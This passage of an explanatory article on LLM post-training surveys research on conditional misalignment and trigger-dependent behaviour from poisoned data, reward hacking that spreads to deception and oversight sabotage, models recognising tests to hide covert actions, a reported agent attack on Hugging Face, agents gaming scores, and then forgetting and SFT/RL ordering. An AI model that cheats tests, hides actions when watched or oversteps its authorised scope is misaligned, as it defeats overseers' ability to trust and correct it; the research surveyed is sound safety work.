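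Stopping training early may prevent the misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. In one example, the model stayed aligned and kept its performance on the task when training stopped after 8 updates instead of 40.

### Repairs that leave a trigger

Misalignment can survive a repair without showing up in ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful chat answers, and others on insecure code followed by helpful answers. They asked the models questions unrelated to programming, with and without a system prompt that required the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

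| Training data | Ordinary prompt | Python-string prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, 20% insecure code | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Mixture, 90% insecure code | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful answers | 0.1 or less | 0.41 |

Mixing in good data had tied the misbehaviour to prompts that looked like coding rather than removing it. Training on good data afterwards worked far better, but the model still gave some misaligned answers under the same prompt, where the original GPT-4o gave none. In another experiment, the training data contained poisonous recipes, but only for fish. The model behaved well on general questions but sometimes gave misaligned answers when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea.

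Bad examples in real training data are usually mixed with many good ones, so misalignment that appears only with a trigger may be the more likely kind in practice. A developer who finds bad data after training should therefore write some test prompts that resemble it, because general safety benchmarks could easily miss the problem.

### When a model learns to cheat

A model can also produce the bad examples itself during RL. If unit tests have a loophole, RL will reward programs that exploit it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Standard safety training fixed its behaviour on chat prompts but not in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Dubiński and colleagues treat this as another case of misalignment that depends on context.

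Other experiments found that cheating spreads, though not always as broadly. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. These models gave no misaligned answers in the main test, but they became more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat during RL also cheated on other programming benchmarks. Cheating began as the rate of genuine success levelled off or fell, so a separate check on genuine success could have exposed it.

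The best remedy is to close the loophole, but developers may not find every loophole. *Inoculation prompting* is a partial substitute. The developer adds an instruction requesting or permitting the bad behaviour to the training prompts, and leaves it out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training does less to change how the model acts without it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the method reduced reward hacking, sycophancy and toxicity learned in fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues say that it substantially reduced the spread of misbehaviour in Anthropic's RL.

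Inoculation can also leave the system prompt as a trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt asking for obviously incorrect answers. When they later used the same system prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if the false training answers had come from another model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. After training on its own answers, similar but harmless prompts caused no misalignment. These results give some support for inoculation in on-policy RL, although on-policy data did not help every model they tested.

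### Agents, and tests that models recognise

Even useful RL can weaken safety if the reward doesn't account for it. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that training models to answer questions with a search tool made them more likely to issue harmful searches. The researchers identified a direction in the models' activations associated with such searches and deducted reward when a query's activations moved towards it. This restored the original level of safety within 200 updates without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

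*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), however, found that safety training directly on agentic tasks survived later training for helpfulness, but the safety training the models had already received from their developers did not seem to carry over well to those tasks. The two papers use different tasks and methods, but both suggest training and testing safety in the setting where the model will act.

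Covert actions, such as deliberately hiding information from a user, are harder to measure because a model may recognise the test. This complicated a 2025 project in which OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained models against such actions. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of tasks when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If training changes only the share of tests it recognises, from 20% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 8% to 2%, but the rate in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, stays at 10%. Developers therefore have to measure recognition as well as behaviour, and make the tests as similar to real use as possible.

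OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. It credits changes ranging from the make-up of the pre-training data to the grading used in RL, so the comparison does not show which stage made the difference. Later that month, according to press reports, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

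OpenAI does not rely on training alone to prevent unauthorised actions. The company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI says it used the time to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It also says its safeguards must detect and contain misaligned actions quickly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

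A teacher model can pass on an unwanted trait even if the trait never appears in the training text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue number sequences. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes became enthusiastic about cats. The researchers found this *subliminal learning* in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model when the student and teacher shared a base model.

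A simplified calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher is the base model with a small change $\Delta$ to its weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the base model's outputs respond to small weight changes. On any prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta$. A student that starts from the same base and takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

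$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the prompts contain only numbers. A student with a different base has a different $J$, so the overlap can be negative. The calculation doesn't predict how strong the effect is or which traits will appear. It applies only loosely when the teacher gets its trait from a prompt, as in the cat experiment.

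The effect may also depend on the training method. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper analyses only open-weight models and cannot show what happened in the GPT experiments.

Filtering the text for mentions of a trait would not have caught this. A teacher from a different model family may be safer in this respect, but on-policy distillation tends to be more stable with specialists trained from the student's own starting model. A developer who uses such a specialist should check its general behaviour, including in areas unrelated to the data, before training the student.

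### Removing a capability by distillation

Distilling a model into a fresh student can also leave out a capability that the teacher has but does not show. Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous capability by *unlearning*, which trains a model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other skills, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the capability back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested why in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, treating Korean as the capability to remove, and a comparison model on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the comparison model's almost exactly in both languages. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster because its weights still held much of what it had known.

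A randomly initialised student trained to match the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model. This advantage remained when the teacher was a bilingual model that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't acquire Korean knowledge that the teacher still has but no longer expresses. In a similar experiment on arithmetic, distillation worked less well after one unlearning method, which had left the teacher with more of the unwanted skill and less of the skills it was meant to keep.

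Training a new network from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the existing one and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's weights, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. When $\alpha$ is 0, the student is the unlearned model, and when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, it is a randomly initialised network. A larger $\alpha$ made the removal more durable, but the repair required more computation. At the strongest settings, the removal was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation.

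The method also slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity in Gemma-2-2B, a real pretrained model. The side effects were larger there, with an average loss of 4.9 points on general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training. In every case, fine-tuning could still restore the capability, just as it could teach it to a model that had never had it.

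Distillation is less suitable for removing a harmful tendency that relies on useful abilities. For example, a model needs to understand deception to recognise a fraudulent email, so a developer would usually want to stop it from deceiving people without removing that understanding.

### Automated repair of known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can find repairs for tendencies like these. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on a small open model, saw the scores and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from stronger models or use test data, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability.

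For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents maximised the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they could not fix one benchmark at the expense of another.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. Methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. However, the repairs were far from complete. In two of the sycophancy runs, the best method closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

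The agents chose different stages for different failures. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used SFT on the model's own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference methods, mostly DPO. For two other failures, they switched from SFT to preference methods when preference methods scored better. These choices partly reflect the published literature the agents had searched, so they are not independent evidence about which stage is best.

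The best automated methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted any. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The checkpoint had already received some supervised alignment training, so the 2,400 examples were only part of the training behind its score. In this test, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model better at recognising tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

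They detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. More fundamentally, agents can only improve what the benchmarks measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leading to false confidence. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive RL on other tasks.

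## Diagnosing a failure and choosing the order of stages

The AI agents that searched for safety repairs could try many training methods on a small model, but a team with a large model may be able to do only two or three runs. The team therefore needs to find out beforehand whether the model lacks a fact, lacks a skill, can't combine the skills it has, or just succeeds too rarely.

### Tests to run before training

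The easiest test is to improve the prompt. If a clearer instruction and a few worked examples fix the failure, the model already has the ability, and training would only save the developer from including the examples every time. Any later training has to beat the model's score with worked examples. If the model answers correctly once the prompt contains the relevant document, it either lacked the fact or couldn't recall it.

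The developer can then sample many answers to each problem and compute pass@k. A sensible minimum for $k$ is the number of answers that RL would sample for each problem, which is 160 in a run with 16 answers per group and ten passes over the problems. The developer should also read some of the correct answers, because pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes.

If the model almost never succeeds, the next step is to test each primitive separately. Suppose an assistant has to work out an invoice by converting a price into euros, applying a discount and adding tax. A probe for the discount gives the model the converted price and tells it to apply the discount, so it doesn't have to decide what to do next. If the model passes the probes for conversion, discount and tax 98%, 97% and 35% of the time, it needs help with adding tax. If the rates are 98%, 97% and 96%, and the errors are independent,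 the model should get about 91% of whole invoices right. If it gets only 2% right, its problem is choosing and ordering the steps.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests another test for that case, called a *handoff curve*. The developer gives the model the first step of a correct solution, then the first two steps, and so on, and measures how often it finishes correctly. If success on invoices jumps from 2% to 80% after one correct step, the model mostly has trouble getting started.

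### Four results and what they predict

Qu uses two of these measurements to predict what RL will do. *Full-solution support* is pass@k at the largest affordable $k$. *Primitive coverage* is the success rate on the weakest primitive,

$$\hat{c}(x) = \min_j q_j(x)$$

where $q_j(x)$ is the chance that the model carries out primitive $j$ of problem $x$ correctly when a probe asks for it. Together they give four cases:

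| | Every primitive is reliable | Some primitive is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete solutions appear** | Amplification: RL can make them common | Mismatch: something is wrong with the measurement |
| **Complete solutions are very rare or absent** | Composition-limited: the model needs help combining steps | Acquisition-limited: the model needs to learn a step first |

The boundaries are not sharp. They depend partly on how many answers RL will sample, and Qu offers no rule for setting them.

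In the mismatch case, the model solves whole problems but fails a probe for a step they supposedly need. Qu advises reading the successful answers before training anything. The model may have used a different method, in which case the developer chose the wrong primitives. It may have carried out the step correctly, in which case the probe is faulty. Or its reasoning may be invalid, for example because it remembered the answer, in which case its success probably won't carry over to new problems.

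Qu tested the framework on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 58213 gives 82135 and then 12135. Each test problem needed two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and the verifier checked every intermediate string. Before RL, Qu used SFT to train copies of each model on F alone or on F and G separately, then trained some copies on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two operations. The table shows single-attempt accuracy, in per cent, before and after the same RL procedure.

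| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

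After SFT on F and G separately, all three models performed both operations almost perfectly, but none solved any test problems in 64 attempts. RL then did not improve the two Qwen models. Mastering every individual operation is therefore not enough for RL to work. 100 examples of combining the operations made a large difference.

Gemma also appeared to start from zero, but it improved. Qu found in Gemma's training logs that, before RL, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If 0.3% of problems are solvable, a test with 150 problems has a 64% chance of containing none of them. So a developer should measure support on the problems that RL will use, and on as many of them as possible.

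The probes were less informative than the framework implies. Models that had seen G only inside 300 combined examples failed nearly every probe for G, yet they sometimes used G correctly in full solutions, and RL improved them. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts RL's results better than support alone. But the probes may indicate how much combined data a model needs. In the table, the models that already knew G solved some problems after 100 combined examples, while the others solved none.

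### Which stage to try first

This table combines Qu's cases with the failures and repairs described so far. Some failures fit more than one row, and a model that lacks a step will often need help combining steps once it has learned the missing one.

| Failure | How it shows in the tests | Try first | Evidence that it worked | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format, or ignored instructions | Worked examples in the prompt fix it | SFT on a small, varied set | The model follows instructions worded in new ways | It disregards parts of the prompt that never varied in training |
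| Right only some of the time | Low pass@1, high pass@k | RL with a verifier | pass@1 on new problems beats both worked examples and a random-reward run | Fewer problems solved given many attempts |
| Can't combine steps | pass@k near zero, probes succeed | SFT on short combinations, then RL | The model solves longer combinations than it saw in SFT | A rigid method that displaces others |
| Lacks a step | pass@k near zero, a probe fails | SFT on a stronger model's solutions, or mid-training | The probe succeeds, and later whole problems do | Confident errors, forgetting |
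| Lacks a fact | No right answer in many samples, but right with the text in the prompt | Search, or training on many restatements | Right answers to reworded and reversed questions | After training, weaker instruction following |
| Recalls a known fact unreliably | The right answer is among many samples | RL on questions with known answers | Better recall of facts that RL did not cover | More guessing |
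| Invents answers | Confident answers where no sample is right | SFT or RL that favours "I don't know" | Far fewer wrong answers, few right ones lost | Refusal to answer questions it could get right |
| Poor quality that no program can check | People prefer other answers | DPO, or RL with a reward model | Blind comparisons and a test unrelated to the reward | Flattery, padding, other reward hacking |
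| Continues a harmful answer once it has begun | Safe on ordinary prompts, unsafe after a harmful opening | SFT on refusals that start partway through | Refusals after harmful openings of many lengths | Refusal of some harmless requests |
| Lost an earlier ability | An earlier checkpoint still has it | On-policy distillation from that checkpoint | The old score returns and the new one holds | Loss of new learning if the prompts overlap with it |
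| Solves problems but fails a probe | High pass@k, low primitive coverage | No training yet | Reading the answers explains the conflict | None |

### How a later stage damages an earlier one

Most of the repairs in the table can damage something else. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of training settings to find each method's best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. At the same score on the new task, RL left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially, most of all after training on mathematics.

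They found that the amount of forgetting followed how far the model had moved from its starting point on the new task's prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model after it. A curve based on this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models. In a toy experiment with a small image network it explained 96%, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%. The KL needs only the new task's prompts, so a developer can track it during training without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

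The toy experiment also suggests why RL stays closer to the original network. The network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, so many different answer patterns were perfect. SFT taught the network one arbitrary pattern, while RL let it settle on any pattern that worked. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to teach the perfect pattern closest to the original network, the network forgot even less than it did with RL.

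The four-answer maths prompt has the same structure, since B, C and D are all right. The perfect policy closest to the original keeps their relative odds, giving B 83%, C 16% and D 0.3%. Its KL from the original, averaged over its own answers, is $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20. SFT on C alone produces a policy with a KL of $-\ln 0.049$, or 3.02. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL reaches the closest perfect policy under idealised conditions. Ordinary gradient steps may shift even more probability to B, but a policy that always gives B still has a KL of only 1.39. The proof uses the opposite direction of KL from the forgetting measurements. That may not matter much, because the proof's direction still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the toy experiment.

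A comparison of four methods on the chemistry task tested which part of RL reduces forgetting. SFT on fresh, correct answers from the current model caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, although it never trained on wrong answers. A preference method that used stored answers, including wrong ones, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. The advantage therefore seems to come from on-policy data and not from training on wrong answers.

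In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing RL's KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons. SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written before training still caused more forgetting than RL for a similar gain. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass over the data reduced forgetting substantially, and takes less compute than sampling at every update.

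Their result looks odd at first because RL minimises reverse KL, which has a reputation for dropping parts of a distribution. They explain it with bell curves. If the model is a single hump, it has to leave its old position to cover a new task, and reverse KL loses slightly more of the overlap with the old position than forward KL (0.70 against 0.64). If the model has one hump for old knowledge and another that can move, reverse KL shifts the movable hump and leaves the old one almost intact. Forward KL pulls probability out of the old hump to cover the new task sooner, and loses 0.12 of the overlap. A language model surely has more than one hump, but this is an illustration, not a measurement of a real model.

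### Is on-policy data really what protects a model?

SFT and RL differ in who writes the answers, in their objective, and in how much feedback each answer carries. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) used distillation to separate these factors. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students to match 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, and repeated the study with Qwen models. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers, whether the loss was forward or reverse KL, and whether the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was low or five times higher.

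The learning rate affected forgetting far more than who wrote the training answers did. Average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the low rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the high rate. In a finer comparison on the arithmetic task, students trained on the teacher's answers forgot slightly less in nearly every case. The direction of KL mainly affected how well the student learned the new skill. Forward KL gave 71–73% accuracy in every arrangement, while accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. With forward KL and a low learning rate, the student learned the task fully and forgot almost nothing, regardless of who wrote the answers.

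These results contradict the idea that on-policy data alone protects a model, but they are compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding about distance. In distillation, every student is trained to match the same teacher, so all of them may end up about equally far from where they started. SFT and RL produce different final models, and RL's is usually closer to the starting model. A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain all of RL's advantage in *RL's Razor*, since that comparison covered many settings.

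The experiments disagree more directly about whether a low learning rate is enough. In *Retaining by Doing*, models trained with SFT at a tenth of the usual rate forgot less but never reached the same score on the new task, even with five times as many passes. One possible reason for the disagreement is that ordinary SFT trains on a single token at each position, while Piskorz and colleagues gave the student the teacher's probability for every token, so each small update carried more information.

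The one consistent benefit of on-policy data in the study was better accuracy on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but it did not reliably last through a later round of RL.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) argues that we can't explain forgetting by how far a model moves unless we also know which states it trained on. Nie damaged a copy of Qwen3-0.6B-Base with deliberately harsh SFT, then used that copy as the teacher for on-policy distillation. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the target task, school maths (GSM8K), and on two tests of what the model had kept.

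| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 | – |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 | 0.0096 |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 0.0109 |
| Distilled from the harsh SFT model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 | 0.0109 |
| RL | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 | 0.0110 |

The last three models drifted equally far but forgot very different amounts. This doesn't test Shenfeld and colleagues' result, because Nie measured drift by comparing the words in sampled texts, which is much cruder than KL. The distilled student beat its teacher on all three tests, as Nie emphasises, but the untrained base model did too, so the student mostly avoided damage rather than overcoming it. The mild SFT run is the most useful result for a developer, since it had the best maths score and lost almost nothing.

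Before using on-policy training just to prevent forgetting, a developer should therefore try SFT at several lower learning rates and plot the score on the new task against the scores on old ones. If no learning rate gives an acceptable trade-off, the next option is to train on the model's own answers and regenerate them on each pass, which takes less compute than full on-policy training.

### Choosing the starting point for RL

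When RL follows SFT, many teams start RL from the SFT checkpoint with the highest score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that this rule works poorly. For one set of Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Eight passes over the same demonstrations gave a better SFT score than two, but a visibly worse result after RL. Training on the shortest demonstrations also raised SFT scores quickly but left less room for RL to improve them. With Qwen3-4B, more SFT raised the SFT score but lowered the score after RL.

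For example, suppose checkpoint X solves 40% of the problems every time and never solves the rest, while checkpoint Y solves 90% of the problems, each in a third of its attempts. X has the better pass@1, at 40% against 30%. But every group of answers from X to the same problem is all right or all wrong, so RL has no differences in reward to learn from, whereas it could raise Y's pass@1 to about 90%. Pass@64 shows this difference, at 40% for X and 90% for Y.

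Kang and colleagues found that pass@k at large $k$ and the loss on demonstrations held out from training both predicted the outcome of RL much better than the SFT score did. The held-out loss rises when the model starts to memorise. A team can discard any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another. A short trial of RL is less reliable, because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish best.

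This qualifies Ren and colleagues' finding that repeated passes make SFT generalise better. Repetition may be a good choice when SFT is the last stage but a bad one when RL follows. The amount of repetition matters, though, since in most of Kang and colleagues' experiments two passes over half the data beat one pass over all of it, both before and after RL.

SFT can also use a loss that leaves RL more to work with. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, replace the usual target, which gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1, with

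$$\pi^*(v) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)\,e^{\beta\,[v = y_t]}}{Z}$$

where $[v = y_t]$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the others, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the RL reweighting formula applied to one token, with the demonstration as the reward (here $\beta$ multiplies the reward instead of dividing it). With $\beta = 10$, a demonstrated token that the base model gives 0.1% gets a target of 96%, and the other tokens share the remaining 4% in their original proportions.

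On Qwen2.5-7B, RL after ordinary SFT left the average over six benchmarks at 55.1%, about the same as SFT alone. RL after the modified SFT reached 59.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores after RL were 34.1% with ordinary SFT and 39.1% with the modified SFT. Before RL, the two Qwen checkpoints had nearly equal pass@1, but the modified one was 5 points higher at pass@8. This is consistent with it having kept more alternatives.

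The size of the Qwen gain is surprising, however, because the new target differs noticeably from the ordinary one only at extremely improbable tokens. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 20 for that model, which gives even a token with a base probability of one in a million a target of 99.8%. Other teams should reproduce the gain before anyone relies on it.

RL can also start much earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on checkpoints from partway through pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model. According to Qu's account, RL improved mathematical reasoning even relatively early in pre-training. SFT followed by RL tended to concentrate the model on fewer answers, while RL without SFT could raise both pass@1 and pass@k at larger $k$. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found after RL may therefore depend partly on the model's earlier training.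 Bansal and colleagues take their results as a reason to use RL earlier and more centrally, but they tested only mathematics on one small model.

SFT is still sometimes useful before RL. Qu's Qwen models gained nothing from RL until SFT had shown them some combinations, and mid-training gave RL a better starting point in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's arithmetic puzzles. The aim of SFT before RL is to make right answers appear on as many training problems as possible, and the developer can stop once they do.

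### Merging the stages

If each stage partly undoes the one before, running them together might work better. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by training on a changing mixture of web text, demonstrations and the model's own successful answers, all with the next-token loss. Text and demonstrations have a weight of 1, wrong answers have a weight of 0, and right answers have a weight of $1/\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. If two of eight answers are right, each of those two has a weight of 4. Conventional training is the special case in which the mixture switches abruptly from one source to the next. InstructGPT's RL stage, which mixed in pre-training updates, was an early step in the same direction.

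They first trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on web text and then on logic puzzles. The merged version added worked puzzle solutions during the last part of pre-training and kept some of them in the mixture during RL. Its best runs ended more accurate than the best conventional runs, including on puzzles larger than any in training. The conventional model had scored higher on the standard puzzles before RL, so a good early score was again misleading. The merged models also predicted ordinary text about as well as a model that had never trained on puzzles, whereas every conventional model had become worse at it. But conventional training gave higher accuracy at some intermediate compute budgets.

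The results were more mixed for a 760-million-parameter model trained on real data. Adding mid-training text during RL on maths reduced forgetting and left maths accuracy about the same, but larger shares of it lowered coding accuracy. After all the models were later trained on coding with RL, the merged ones still performed better. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for the mid-training text because it reduced forgetting only by giving up much of the improvement in maths.

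Song and colleagues tried more merged configurations than conventional ones, so part of the lead may come from a wider search. Their method also discards the model's wrong answers, although Abdulsalam and colleagues found such answers useful for learning difficult combinations. Song and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a finished model to a new task will still need a separate stage. Most companies have to adapt a finished model, because they start from one that somebody else trained.

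### A company assistant from start to finish

Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. It started with Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. The lab measured knowledge with questions about the documents, and instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark of requests where a program can check whether the model did what was asked.

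Qwen3-8B scored 85% on instruction following but only 18% on knowledge of the documents, none of which had been in its pre-training data. The model lacked the facts, so RL would have had almost nothing to reinforce. The lab therefore trained it on the documents by next-token prediction. Knowledge rose to 43%, but instruction following fell to 45%.

The usual precaution is to mix in some of the original training data, but Qwen's developers have not released it. The lab instead had Qwen3-8B answer a broad set of chat prompts and mixed those answers with the documents. The model's own answers preserved its chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. With 70% documents and 30% chat, instruction following fell only from 85% to 79%, but the model learned less about the documents. No mixture kept instruction following at 85%. When trained with LoRA, the model learned less and still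 forgot.

Finally, the lab used on-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The retrained model answered chat prompts, and the original scored each token of its answers.

| Step | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70–30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

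Distillation restored most of the lost instruction following and also raised the score on the documents. The chat prompts contained nothing about the company, so the model probably became better at answering questions with facts it had already learned. The prompts need to exclude topics covered in the documents because the teacher was never trained on those documents. On a question about the company, its guesses would push the student away from the right answer.

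Another of the lab's experiments suggests that more SFT on the original model's answers, though simpler, would not have worked as well. The lab trained Qwen3-32B by SFT on answers the same model had just generated, which should have changed nothing on average, but its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The lab attributes this to small chance differences between each batch and the model's true distribution. The first update changes the model slightly, and from then on the stored answers come from an earlier version of it. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps generating new answers and the teacher stays fixed, so small deviations get corrected instead of adding up.

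The lab proposes repeating the cycle as a company's documents change, each time training on the new text and then distilling from the earlier model. It reports one cycle, which lowered the instruction-following score by 2 points. If every cycle lowered it that much, ten would lower it by 20 points, so a company that adopts this method should keep the original model as the teacher and compare every new version with it.
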